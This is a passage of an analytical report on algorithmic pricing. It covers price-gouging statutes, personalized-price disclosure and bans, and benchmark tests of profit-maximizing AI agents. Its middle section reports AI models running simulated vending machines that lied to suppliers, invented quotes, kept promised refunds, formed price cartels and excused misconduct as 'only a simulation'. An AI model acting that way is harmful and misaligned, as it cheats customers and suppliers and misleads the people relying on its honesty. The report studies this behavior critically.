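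Laws passed in retaliation also bind sellers who did nothing to provoke them. The grocery chain with virtually no surge pricing must follow the same rules as a competitor that charged each shopper the most it could. A seller deciding alone therefore has little reason to hold back for fear of a law, since its restraint will hardly affect whether the law passes. Even an optimizer with a time horizon of many years would treat the law as something competitors bring about.

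### Price rises in an emergency

The oldest rules of this kind are price-gouging statutes, which most American states have. California's applies once an official declares an emergency, and for most goods it lasts 30 days unless officials extend it. A seller may not raise the price of food, fuel, emergency supplies and many other goods by more than 10%. The exception is a rise that comes directly from higher costs, and even then the price may be no more than 10% above the new cost plus the seller's customary markup. If *p*₀ and *c*₀ are again the usual price and cost, and *p*₁ and *c*₁ the new ones, a seller breaks the law roughly when

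*p*₁ > 1.1 · *p*₀ and *p*₁ > 1.1 · (*c*₁ + *p*₀ − *c*₀)

Apart from the 10% allowance, this rule is the same as the dual entitlement rule, which fits most of the Canadian survey answers. Suppose the $40 fan costs the shop $32. After a declared emergency, the shop may charge $44 but not $60. If the shop's cost rises to $44 and its markup is treated as a fixed $8, it may charge up to $57.20, which is 10% above the $52 total.

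New York's price-gouging statute forbids "unconscionably excessive" prices during an abnormal disruption of the market, but sets no percentage. In *People v. Two Wheel Corp.* (1988), about generators sold after a hurricane, the state's highest court held that sellers gouge by using the leverage the disruption gives them, rather than by exceeding a fixed limit. The Canadians surveyed about a grocery chain took a similar view, objecting about as much to a 5% price difference as to a 15% one.

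The statutes apply only in an emergency, so the $60 fan is legal in an ordinary heat wave, though most survey respondents condemned even a grocer who charged more for scarce apples. An algorithm can also raise prices long before an official declares an emergency. The economist's objection to these laws is serious, because at $40, 80 people go home without a fan and the shop has no extra revenue to pay for a rush delivery. The cost exception helps only if the shop will order expensive stock without earning more on it than usual.

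### Labels on personalized prices

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act (2025) requires a business that advertises a price set by an algorithm using a consumer's personal data to add the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA", according to the text published by the New York State Senate. The Act does not limit the price itself. Insurance Journal's *New York Law Requiring Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Goes Into Effect* (2025) lists exemptions for insurers, other regulated financial firms, and some transport and delivery services that use location to price a trip.

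The law was due to start in July 2025, but the National Retail Federation, a trade group, sued first. It argued that the state was violating shops' constitutional right to free speech by forcing them to display a misleading and alarming message. Federal judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the case that October, finding the label factual and reasonably related to informing consumers. The law took effect on November 10.

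The retailers' objection to what the label leaves out has some merit. Shoppers see the same words whether they get a personal discount or a personal surcharge, and they don't learn what anyone else pays. Leibbrandt's sellers held back when customers could compare prices. New York's label doesn't allow that comparison, so it will probably restrain sellers less.

The European Union adopted a similar duty earlier. Since May 2022, Directive 2019/2161 has required online sellers to tell consumers before a purchase if they personalized the price using automated decision-making. The duty doesn't cover prices that change with demand but are the same for everyone. Britain, which had left the EU, has no equivalent rule and relies on general consumer law. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to enforce that law with fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover,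 without first going to court.

American federal regulators also favor disclosure. In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2–0 to seek comments on a draft policy, as DLA Piper's *FTC seeks comment on proposed enforcement policy statement regarding personalized pricing* (2026) reports. It was still a proposal in mid-October. The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) concedes that Congress has not given the agency power to ban the practice outright. The agency can act against deceptive and unfair conduct, and its argument has these steps:

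1. In many markets, shoppers reasonably expect the listed price to be the price anyone else would see at the same place and time.
2. A seller who personalizes the price and keeps quiet about it misleads them.
3. The omission matters, because shoppers who knew could browse privately, try another shop or buy nothing.
4. The seller should therefore disclose that the price is personal, on what basis, and which types of data it used.

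Under this argument, a shop that never promised equal prices can still deceive people who expect them, which makes an unwritten norm something close to an implied term. WilmerHale's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026) quotes the draft's example of a disclosure that would probably be enough, in which the shop tells the customer that it estimated their willingness to pay from earlier purchases through the same account.

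But a duty to disclose personalized prices can weaken if it depends on what customers expect. The FTC accepts that personalized prices are a long-established norm in some markets, such as insurance and credit, where they reflect each customer's risk. If grocers personalized prices openly for ten years, shoppers might stop expecting equal ones, and a grocer that didn't disclose the practice would no longer be deceiving anybody. In the Zurich experiments, the offers people considered acceptable depended on the market they had just left, which suggests that such a shift is possible.

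Disclosure helps least where customers have the fewest choices. Willkie (2026) lists some of the FTC's hypothetical cases: a delivery company that charges more when data suggest the customer can't easily leave home, a hotel that raises its rate for someone traveling to a funeral, and a ride service that charges more to people without a competitor's app on their phone. In each, the company uses data to find a person who is unlikely to refuse. A housebound customer who sees a label saying the price is personalized still needs the food. In *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing* (2026), the think tank Center for American Progress argues that the agency should go further and limit how companies may use personal data.

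### What three states have banned

Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey do limit the use of data. The table compares their laws with the other rules.

| Rule | What it covers | Norm it writes down | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's price-gouging statute | Many goods and services after an official declares an emergency | No large rise in an emergency unless costs rise | In force |
| EU Directive 2019/2161 | Online and other distance sales | Disclosure | May 2022 |
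| New York's disclosure act | Most businesses | Disclosure | November 2025 |
| Maryland's HB 895 | Untaxed food in large stores and from delivery services | No use of personal data to raise a price | October 2026 |
| Connecticut's SB 4 | Retail goods and food delivery; other businesses must add a label | No use of personal data, with exceptions; disclosure | February 2027 |
| New Jersey's Fair Price Protection Act | Groceries, household supplies, toiletries and pet food | No use of personal data to vary a price | August 2027 |
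| FTC's draft policy | Markets where shoppers expect one price | Disclosure | Proposed |

Each of the three state laws depends on the use of personal data, and none requires a store to charge everyone the same price. A store that assigned prices to shoppers at random, as Amazon said it had done in 2000 and Instacart in 2025, would therefore seem to fall outside all three. Those tests still angered people, so a designer who relied only on these laws to identify what customers object to would wrongly conclude that random prices are harmless.

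The exceptions seem to follow public opinion more closely. All three states allow price differences that reflect the cost of serving a customer and loyalty programs that shoppers choose to join. Connecticut and New Jersey also permit discounts for broad groups, such as veterans, on published terms. Loyalty cards and student discounts were the two most popular practices in the Dutch survey.

Maryland's law leaves a significant gap because it forbids using data to set a *higher* price without specifying the baseline for comparison. TechRadar's *A transparent, consistent price at the register* (2026) reports critics' worry that stores could manipulate that baseline. A store could list a $4 carton of eggs at $6 and send personal $2 coupons to everyone except the shoppers it expects to pay $6. Maryland also exempts prices that customers get by agreeing to share their data. New Jersey closes more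 of this gap because it also bans lower personal prices, unless the discount has public, uniform conditions.

New Jersey also bars food stores from newly adopting electronic shelf labels for a year from February 2027, while officials study them. The labels had hardly changed pricing at the chain that researchers tracked. New York's legislature voted in June 2026 to ban surveillance pricing but did not restrict the labels (Campbell, 2026, *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive*).

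That New York bill, the One Fair Price Act, would apply to nearly all businesses. Governor Kathy Hochul has until the end of 2026 to sign or veto it, while Colorado's governor vetoed a bill on personalized prices and wages (Frankfurt Kurnit's *Midyear Personalized Pricing Roundup*). New York City's council has approved its own ban, the second by an American city (Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing*). A California bill passed both houses but missed a midnight deadline for its last vote (Novak, 2026, *California's Surveillance Pricing Bill Misses Deadline to Advance to Gov. Newsom's Desk*). California has, however, restricted some pricing tools that use competitors' data. Such laws are meant to prevent collusion between sellers, so Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* separates them from laws on personal data.

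### Fines as a cost of doing business

An optimizer that maximizes revenue minus costs treats a law as one more expected cost. BCLP's *New York's Sweeping Algorithmic Pricing Reforms* gives the penalty under the disclosure act as $1,000 per violation, with no need to prove that any individual suffered harm. Suppose a shop earns an extra $20 on a fan by hiding the label, and each sale counts as one violation. The expected fine exceeds the gain if the chance of paying it is above 2%. Under the One Fair Price Act, a first violation could cost $5,000, which would lower that threshold to 0.4%.

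Laws on algorithmic pricing may still be hard to enforce. Witnesses at a Senate hearing in August 2026 stressed how difficult it is for consumers and regulators to spot these practices, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. In New York and Connecticut, only the attorney general can enforce the pricing law. In Maryland, consumer protection officials must warn a business and give it 45 days to put things right before they take action. A pricing system that treated fines as the only reason to obey Maryland's law would break it until the warning arrived and then stop, and the business would pay no fine.

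New Jersey lets customers sue for three times their loss, but nobody yet knows how to calculate it. If a shopper pays $5 for coffee that her neighbour got for $4, a court might find that she lost $1, or that she lost nothing because everyone would have paid $5 without personalized pricing.

### Do personalized prices help poorer customers?

Opponents of bans argue that a personal discount can let someone buy a product they would otherwise go without. Steptoe's *Limits on Surveillance Pricing* gives the example of a coupon for a product the customer hasn't bought for several months. Suppose a fan costs a shop $32, and one customer would pay up to $60 for it and another up to $38. If the shop charges everyone the same price, it does best at $60, selling one fan for a profit of $28. At $38 it would sell two but earn only $12. Sending the second customer a coupon that lowers her price to $36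 earns the shop another $4 and gets her a fan, while the first customer still pays $60.

The result reverses if the second customer would pay $50. The best single price is then $50, which earns $36 from two sales. Personal data let the shop charge the first customer $60, so he loses $10 and she gains nothing. Theory alone can't show which case is more common, and the FTC admits that nobody knows how widely businesses personalize prices. But *FTC proposal would require retailers to be transparent about personalized pricing* (Durbin, 2026) mentions a preliminary FTC study that found grocers, clothing companies and others using outside firms to help them personalize prices.

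Both sides can cite Dubé and Misra's (2023) *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, a field experiment with personalized prices at an online recruitment company. More than 60% of customers came out ahead, and profit was 19% higher than with the best single price, but customers as a group lost. Most customers can gain while the group loses if the losses are larger. For example, if six customers save $2 each and four pay $5 more, the group is $8 worse off. Dubé and Misra add that someone who gives extra weight to the worse-off customers might still consider the change an improvement. But the customers were employers advertising jobs, so the experiment is weak evidence about what poor households would pay for food.

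Personalized prices favor the poor only if the data mainly reflect how much money people have. Data can also reflect a lack of alternatives. In 2012 *The Wall Street Journal* found that the website of Staples, an office-supply chain, tended to show lower prices to people who lived near a competitor's store. The areas that usually got the discounts had higher average incomes than the others. Staples may not have intended this, because a system that looked only for customers likely to shop elsewhere would produce the same pattern.

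Competition might protect customers, since a shop that overcharges one of them gives a competitor a reason to make her a better offer. But consumers can end up worse off when only some companies in a market can personalize prices than when all or none do, according to Rhodes and Zhou (2024), which the FTC cites. A large retailer with years of purchase records competing against small shops without any looks more like that case. The FTC reads the research as a whole as showing that some consumers gain while others lose, and that consumers become less likely to benefit as the methods get more sophisticated.

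Supporters of bans appeal to people's expectations about prices as well as to who pays less. The privacy lawyer Calli Schroeder told Colorado legislators that people "reasonably expect to pay the same prices as their neighbors", as California Insider's *What to Know About Surveillance Pricing as States Crack Down on Usage* (2026) reports. A tally of savings and surcharges leaves out that expectation, although many people told pollsters they would accept smaller discounts to have it met. Imposing this preference on someone who can afford a product only with a coupon is harder to defend. Exempting discounts with public conditions is a compromise, but it wouldn't help a person whose need shows up only in private data.

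A ban on personalized prices may also cost sellers less than they fear. *Personalized Pricing and the Value of Time* (Buchholz and colleagues, 2025) uses data from a ride-hailing platform to estimate that personalized fares would lower passengers' gains by 2.5% while raising total gains for everyone involved by 5.2%. The paper also models fares that depend on how long a passenger would wait for each driver but use no data about the passenger. Under those fares, the platform keeps much of the extra profit from personalized fares, and passengers gain too.

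## Tests of AI agents told to maximize profit

Pricing laws cover software that sets prices. A language-model agent that runs a shop also negotiates with wholesalers, answers complaints and decides who gets a refund, so it can treat people unfairly without changing a price. Since early 2025, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has been putting them in charge of vending machines, most of them simulated, and publishing what they do to make money.

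### A year with a simulated vending machine

The original test, *Vending-Bench* (2025), was designed to measure whether a model could keep doing a simple job for a long time, not whether it acted fairly. Ordering drinks and setting prices is easy on any given day, but the early models often did worse as the weeks passed.

The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives the agent $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine. The agent finds wholesalers online, bargains with them by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the location. Some suppliers overcharge or go back on their terms, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers write to demand refunds. The instructions tell the agent to do "whatever it takes" and that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" when the year ends. In a second version, the Arena, several agents run machines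 at the same location. They can email and trade with each other, but each is scored separately.

In the earlier formula for an optimizer's score, this means *w*, the weight on breaking norms, is zero and the last day that counts is day 365. A zero weight is common in such tests. *AutoVend* (2026) reviews a range of them, covering online shops and a supermarket, and finds that they judge a business mainly by the money it accumulates.

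### How the 2026 models treated customers and suppliers

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, ended a simulated year of running a vending machine with about $8,017, compared with $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes a simulated customer who bought an expired Snickers bar and asked for a refund, which the model promised but never paid. Inc. quotes the model's reasoning about a $3.50 refund. The model considered retaliation, writing that "the risk of bad reviews or escalation is real", but weighed this against the time it would take to process the payment and kept the money.

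According to the fan site Claude World, Opus 4.6 listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successes in its review of the year and credited it with saving hundreds of dollars. The model also got a 40% discount by falsely telling a supplier that it bought from nobody else.

Its successor, Opus 4.7, received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items and paid none of them, and it invented competing quotes when bargaining with suppliers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refunded every customer and quoted real prices. GPT-5.5 made more money when the two competed in the Arena, but Opus 4.7 made more when each ran a machine alone.

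In May 2026 Anthropic's next model, Opus 4.8, behaved better and earned less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model still joined price cartels, in which sellers agree to keep prices up, but Andon Labs found no case of the deception that earlier Claude models had practised. Most of the causes that Andon Labs lists for the low score are unrelated to honesty. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much cash to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, including over $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It often left its machine mostly empty, and in the Arena it kept the price of a Coke well above its competitors' even after sales had stopped. It also did much better when Andon Labs allowed it less reasoning. Honesty might explain only its weaker bargaining. Opus 4.7 had talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, with the help of invented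 quotes.

When Opus 4.8 declined to fix prices, it tended to write that doing so was risky and probably against the rules. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written that ethics mattered more than short-term gains. Restraint based on risk should disappear when punishment no longer seems likely, whereas restraint based on ethics works more like a positive *w*.

Claude Fable 5 followed in June. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model found excuses for bad conduct more often than any other Andon Labs had tested. It called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered proposing it to a competitor as "market stabilization". It also wrote that it could reasonably skip a payment it owed "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". In a separate set of simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared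 with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8, though two identical models would show a gap that large by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 still finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the Arena.

The July games matched Claude Opus 5 against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3. Over six Arena games, Opus 5 refunded a total of $8.54, while Sol refunded $655 and won. TechFeed gives the average balances as about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. Sol's refunds came to only about $109 a game, and it was not especially honest with its competitors, so its win doesn't prove that treating customers well is profitable. According to TechCrunch's account, quoted in Reece (2026), all three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, which broke the pact but did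 not hurt customers.

Opus 5 also earned a much higher amount, an average of $11,182, when it ran a machine without competitors. That was the record when the model came out. Some reports confuse the two results. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), for example, gives $11,182 as the result of a year of competition.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three of these newer models, tested in September, lied to suppliers. Because models often misremember prices, Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. Opus 5.5 once took the prices it had paid, cut them by about a fifth, and told a new supplier that its old distributor had charged those amounts for months. In another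 run it was paying $1.35 for a soda, told a competing wholesaler that it paid $1.00, and got that price. It also refused customers refunds. But it considered price-fixing about thirty times and rejected it every time, whereas Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. How a model treats one kind of counterparty is evidently a poor guide to how it will treat another.

### Why the test can't show retaliation

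The table gives the average balance for models that ran a machine alone. The conduct in the last column comes from Arena games as well as solo runs.

| Model | Solo balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers; sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Lied to suppliers; paid almost no refunds |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Lied to suppliers; paid no refunds |
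| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and competitors; refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers; refused refunds |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Lied to suppliers; promised refunds and kept the money |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices; refunded everyone |

The most honest models are at the top and bottom of the ranking. The models also differ in how well they find suppliers and keep the machine full, so the ranking is weak evidence of how much any particular kind of conduct earned.

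A real vending machine has regular customers. Suppose one of them buys a drink every week, and each drink earns the machine $1. If the agent keeps $3.50 it owes her on day 200 and she never returns, it loses about 23 sales by the end of the year and ends up nearly $20 worse off. If it does so on day 350, it loses only two sales and ends up $1.50 ahead. In Vending-Bench, the agent might end up $3.50 ahead in both cases, because Andon Labs lists the day of the week, the season, the weather and the price as influences on sales but does not mention how the machine treated earlier customers.

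That list may be incomplete, but even if the simulation contains some penalty, the scores are too noisy to show it. Refusing refunds saved Opus 4.6 a few hundred dollars over a year. Andon Labs gives Opus 5's average balance as $11,182 plus or minus $2,094. A loss or gain of a few hundred dollars in sales would be too small to detect with that margin.

Unpaid refunds carried no clear penalty, so the test is good evidence of how agents behave when they are told only to maximize profit and their score doesn't discourage such behavior. It can't show that this objective backfires, because that would require customers who remember how they were treated.

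### Models that know it's a game

Many readers of these results object that the models were only playing a game. Fable 5 wrote that its customers were part of a simulation, and a person who bluffs at poker may be honest at work. People also bluff in real negotiations. On this view, a competent human player would have done much the same.

The instructions make the objection more serious. A model told simply to make money can still assume that the owner cares about the shop's reputation. Telling it to do whatever it takes, because only the bank balance counts, nearly rules out that assumption, so the test partly measures how literally a model follows an extreme order.

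But GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra took the same test without lying, so the instructions don't force a model to cheat. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs also argues that knowing it is in a simulation doesn't make a model safe. According to TechFeed, he reasons that people can tell a video game from real life, but nobody has established that AI models can do so as reliably. An agent that treats people decently only when it believes they are real must judge correctly every time, even though real and simulated customer complaints both arrive as a few lines of text.

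Models that are aware they are in a simulation don't always behave worse. Andon Labs found that this awareness sometimes led Opus 4.8 to wonder what punishments the designers might have programmed. This makes it hard to use Vending-Bench to predict how often these models would withhold a refund from a real customer. It is safer to read the results as a list of things an agent may try.

### Simulated customers who stay too long

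A designer could try to fix the test by adding customers who get annoyed and leave. Language models can play these customers cheaply, as they already do in many tests and training programs for AI agents. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, checked whether simulated customers behave like real ones, using 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and parents who had come to a Chinese matchmaking service to find a partner for a grown-up child. Of these parents, 793 paid.

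Earlier checks had compared simulated customers with people whom researchers paid to act as customers, for instance by booking a flight. Someone told to book a flight never truly decides against it, whereas Chen's customers were free to lose interest, and many did.

Chen picked up to three points in each of 374 of the conversations, gave a language model the conversation so far and the parent's profile, and asked it to write the parent's next message. Chen then had a language model sort the real and simulated messages by how close the writer seemed to a purchase. Since both messages followed the same conversation and were judged by the same rater, most of the difference should come from the simulated customer. The table shows messages from people who did not actually buy.

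| Stage | Real customers | Simulated customers |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| Considering | 21.9% | 40.1% |
| Deciding to buy | 4.3% | 4.3% |

One real parent had written "Busy" where the simulated parent asked "How much?" The simulation was nearly right on average for people who went on to buy. Its errors were concentrated among customers who were about to leave, who matter most in a test of retaliation.

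Chen told the model that it could be uninterested, impatient or silent. This fixed the overall average, but mostly by making everyone more resistant. Actual buyers now seemed too reluctant, and the gap between the model's errors for buyers and non-buyers hardly changed. The model could not reliably predict who should walk away. Chen suspects that this comes from training models to be helpful and engaged, which gives them few examples of people who answer curtly and then disappear.

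The problem gets worse if an agent learns from simulated customers. After the sales agent pitched its service, 45% of the real replies showed a customer considering it, compared with 75% of the simulated ones. Suppose a trainer gives an agent 10 points for each customer who is considering a purchase, and a gentler approach earns an average of 5 points with either kind of customer. A pitch earns about 4.5 points with real customers, so an agent trained on them should learn to be gentle. It earns 7.5 with simulated customers, so an agent trained on those learns to pitch. Evaluating the agent over a longer period wouldn't correct this, because simulated customers keep asking about the price after a pitch that would have driven real ones away.

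In the earlier formula, this is an error in E, the system's expectation of what its actions will earn. It can mislead even an owner who wants to keep customers happy. The agent would pass its tests, and the owner would first see retaliation from real people after deploying it.

Chen's evidence has some limits. The parents could have resisted because they were busy or found the service expensive, and nobody asked whether they thought it unfair. The simulation produced no extra decisions to buy, so a trainer who rewarded only completed sales might get a less distorted result. The test also covered one reply at a time, in a single market where people often refuse indirectly. Other studies, including some in English, have found simulated users too cooperative, but only Chen's compares the errors for people who really bought and people who didn't.

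Training the simulator on real customers may help. *Sell More, Play Less* (2026) trained a small model on more than 8,000 annotated sales conversations, then on 268 pairs of good and bad replies chosen to stop it sounding like an assistant. The model stayed in character better than existing simulators, but it could still be far too patient and stay in conversations that a real customer would leave.

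### The same seller with four objectives

Simulated customers can be slow to punish even a seller who cheats them. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) studies a simulated market that resembles car repair, where only the expert knows what is wrong. Each customer is equally likely to have a big problem or a small one. A cheap repair costs the expert 2 and fixes only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and fixes both. A fixed problem is worth 10 to the customer, who can also decline to buy and get 1.6. The expert posts a price for each repair, and can do the cheap one while charging for the expensive one.

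Erlei and Meub had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play four experts and four customers over 16 rounds. They varied the sentence that gave the experts their objective, telling them to maximize their own payoff, to care only about fairness between themselves and the customer, or to maximize the total payoff of both. A fourth version gave no objective. The table shows the results when customers could recognize an expert who had treated them badly before, alongside results for human players in a similar experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011).

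| Expert's objective | Big problems given the cheap repair | Overcharging | Expert's profit per round | Customer's profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 100% | 95% | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| None stated | 87% | 100% | 2.17 | 2.87 |
| Fairness | 5% | 21% | 0.93 | 4.42 |
| Total payoff | 3% | 7% | −1.06 | 6.42 |
| Human players | 64% | 62% | 2.65 | 0.94 |

A single sentence took fraud from nearly constant to rare. Experts with no stated objective cheated almost as much as selfish ones, so not mentioning fairness had much the same effect in this market as ruling it out. That may be partly because the instructions told every model to find a strategy for playing the game, which could encourage self-interested play. GPT-5.1 is also an older model now, and newer models may behave differently when given no objective.

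Customers who met selfish experts kept coming back, although they earned only 0.87 a round, little more than half of what they would have earned by staying out of the market. They looked mainly at the price, and even their refusals had little to do with honesty. When the market ran for only one round, they avoided both the selfish and the fairness-minded experts and visited only those who maximized the total payoff and charged very little. A designer who used these customers to test whether sellers lose business by cheating would conclude that they don't.

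In one version of the market, selfish experts did earn less than fairness-minded ones, at 0.85 a round compared with 1.15. Customers in this version could see which repair they had received, and the expert had to charge the price of that repair. Selfish experts undercut each other until customers paid about 2.86. They nearly always did the cheap repair, which cost them 2, so they kept about 0.86. Fairness-minded experts charged about 5.78 on average and still found customers. The selfish objective therefore produced less profit because of a price war, without customers having to retaliate.

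The other objectives also caused problems. Experts who cared only about fairness often sold the expensive repair to people with small problems, which wasted 4 units each time, apparently because it made the two sides' earnings more equal. Experts who maximized the total payoff set prices so low that they lost money when customers could not check the repair, which would force a real business to close.

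### Shops with real customers

In the first well-known trial with real people, by contrast, the agent was too generous to its customers. In Project Vend, in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. They instructed it to make a profit, but the shop lost money. Customers talked the model into giving them discount codes over the office messaging system, and it gave away some items, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. It offered 25% off to Anthropic's employees, who were nearly all of its customers. At that discount, any item marked up by less than a third sells at a loss. When somebody pointed out the problem, the model announced that it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

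Anthropic suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to requests. The same habit seems to make simulated customers too patient and unwilling to leave, so one kind of training may cause both problems. Reporters later manipulated another machine, in the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal*, into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

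Project Vend and Vending-Bench both gave agents the goal of making a profit, so the objective alone doesn't determine whether an agent cheats its customers or is cheated by them. The agent's training and skill also matter, and so do its customers. Office workers who enjoy testing a chatbot push much harder than a simulated customer who asks once for $3.50. The shop in Project Vend was generous but not fair, because workers who pestered it paid less than others, which breaks the norm that everyone should pay the same price.

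Later AI-run shops have had trouble attracting customers. Andon Labs opened a store in San Francisco that an AI manages, and a reporter who visited in September 2026 found no customers and a business losing money fast. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AIs think up businesses and run them for profit in the real world. Eight of the businesses, including one that prints same-day funeral programs, had together made 11 sales and lost $1,142. Customers can complain, post bad reviews or stay away, but with so few sales nobody could tell whether people were staying away in protest or just weren't interested.

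## What a better objective would have to include

Andon Labs scored its agents only on their bank balances, and many kept refunds they owed. An owner who wants an agent to treat people better can make the score cover a longer period, add rules, or change what the score counts. Three cases show how much each change helps.

A hardware store has 100 snow shovels priced at $15 when a storm arrives. All of them would still sell at $20, earning the store an extra $500, but everyone would see the new price. Each customer who left in anger would cost the store $100 over the next year.

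An online shop can tell from its data that one customer can't easily leave home. The shop could charge her $48 for a fan that everybody else gets for $40, and she would have no way to find out.

A customer who paid $40 for a fan that never worked has since moved into a care home. The shop owes her the money and still has her card details, but she is too ill to write, phone or post a review.

Suppose the right conduct is to keep the shovels at $15, charge the housebound customer $40 and pay the refund, though some economists would dispute the shovel price. The table shows what five kinds of system would do.

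| What the system maximizes | Shovels after the storm | Hidden $48 price | Refund to the care home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's profit | Raises the price | Charges it | Keeps the money |
| A year's profit, with accurate prediction of retaliation | Holds the price if more than five customers would leave | Charges it | Keeps the money |
| Profit under fixed rules | Goes up to the limit in the rule | Charges $40 if a rule covers personal data | Pays if a rule covers refunds |
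| Profit minus a large enough weight on breaches, seen or unseen | Holds the price | Charges $40 | Pays |
| The same, but unsure of the norm and able to ask | Asks first | May not ask about a single sale | Pays |

A system that maximizes today's profit fails in every case, because treating people unfairly doesn't reduce today's profit. A system that maximizes profit over a whole year and predicts perfectly who will leave does better only in the shovel case, and only if enough customers would leave. The housebound customer and the woman in the care home can't do anything that would affect the profit it forecasts.

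Fixed rules can cover all three cases if their writers anticipated such cases. Even then, an optimizer will go as far as a rule allows. Under a 10% limit like California's, it would raise the price of a $15 shovel to $16.50. Rules also go wrong in situations their writers didn't foresee, as when Uber switched off surge pricing during the taxi drivers' protest at Kennedy Airport.

Another option is to put the norm into the score itself, through the term *w* · V(*a*) in the earlier formula. Let V be the number of dollars an action takes from people by breaching a norm, whether or not they know about it, and let *w* be 1.5. Raising the price of the shovels then adds $500 to the score and subtracts $750. Overcharging the housebound customer adds $8 and subtracts $12, and keeping the refund adds $40 and subtracts $60. Any weight above 1 has the same effect, because each dollar taken in breach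 of the norm then lowers the score by more than it raises it. The shop can still raise a price only to cover a higher wholesale cost, since V is then zero.

Even with a weight, however, a breach can raise the score if it earns enough. If a breach took $500 from customers but earned the store $1,000, perhaps because it also saved staff time, the score would rise by $250 and the system would go ahead. An owner might want to allow this for prices but not for fraud, and could add a few absolute rules.

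How the designer measures V also matters. If the system learns V from complaints and lost customers, V is zero for the housebound customer, and the system is again predicting retaliation. The designer needs judgments from people who know what the shop did. Kahneman and colleagues got such judgments by describing each case to Canadians. Surveys like theirs identify a breach better than they measure its size, which is why V counts dollars here.

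Suppose the system is unsure whether a norm applies and estimates a 50% chance that charging $20 for a shovel breaks it. Raising the price adds $500 to the system's score if the price is acceptable and subtracts $250 if it isn't, for an average gain of $125. If the system asks first and raises the price only when that is acceptable, the average gain is $250. Asking is worthwhile if it costs less than the $125 difference in time and lost sales.

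By the same calculation, asking the question is worth only $2 for the $48 fan, so a system that judged each sale separately would often overcharge the customer without asking. It should ask about pricing policies instead, because a question about a policy that affects 10,000 customers would be worth $20,000.

The answer also depends on whom the system asks, since an owner who keeps the extra $8 may approve. People can be slow to respond, as when Uber took nearly an hour to switch off surge pricing during the London Bridge attack. If the system waits for an answer, it needs a safe default, such as yesterday's price. A system that puts no weight on the norm has little reason to ask about it, except to find out whether anyone would object.

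### Where better prediction makes things worse

Better predictions would prevent many breaches of fairness by a system that maximizes a year's profit, because the forecast would include the losses when customers find out, for example from a neighbour who mentions what she paid or a nephew who checks his aunt's bank statements. But the same forecast would also identify customers who are unlikely to find out, and treating them unfairly could still increase profit.

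*Personalized Pricing in Social Networks with Individual and Group Fairness Considerations* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that sets personalized prices for customers in a social network, assuming that each compares her price with the average her contacts pay. If she pays more than they do, the system lowers its forecast of how likely she is to buy, and if she pays less, it raises the forecast. This gives the system a profit incentive to avoid charging people more than their friends. The incentive doesn't protect a customer with no contacts in the network, because the formula sets her price difference to zero and so applies no penalty.

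Chen and colleagues add a limit on the gap between the average prices of two groups, such as men and women, because they expect regulators to demand one. That limit doesn't protect an isolated customer either. If the shop overcharges one woman by $8 and undercharges another by $8, the average for women stays the same.

Sellers can also make it harder for customers to compare what they pay. *Price fairness and strategic obfuscation* (2021) finds that obscuring prices reduces customers' concern about what their peers pay and gives sellers more power over prices. This power is limited because customers then become more aware of unfairness in how they and the seller divide the gains.

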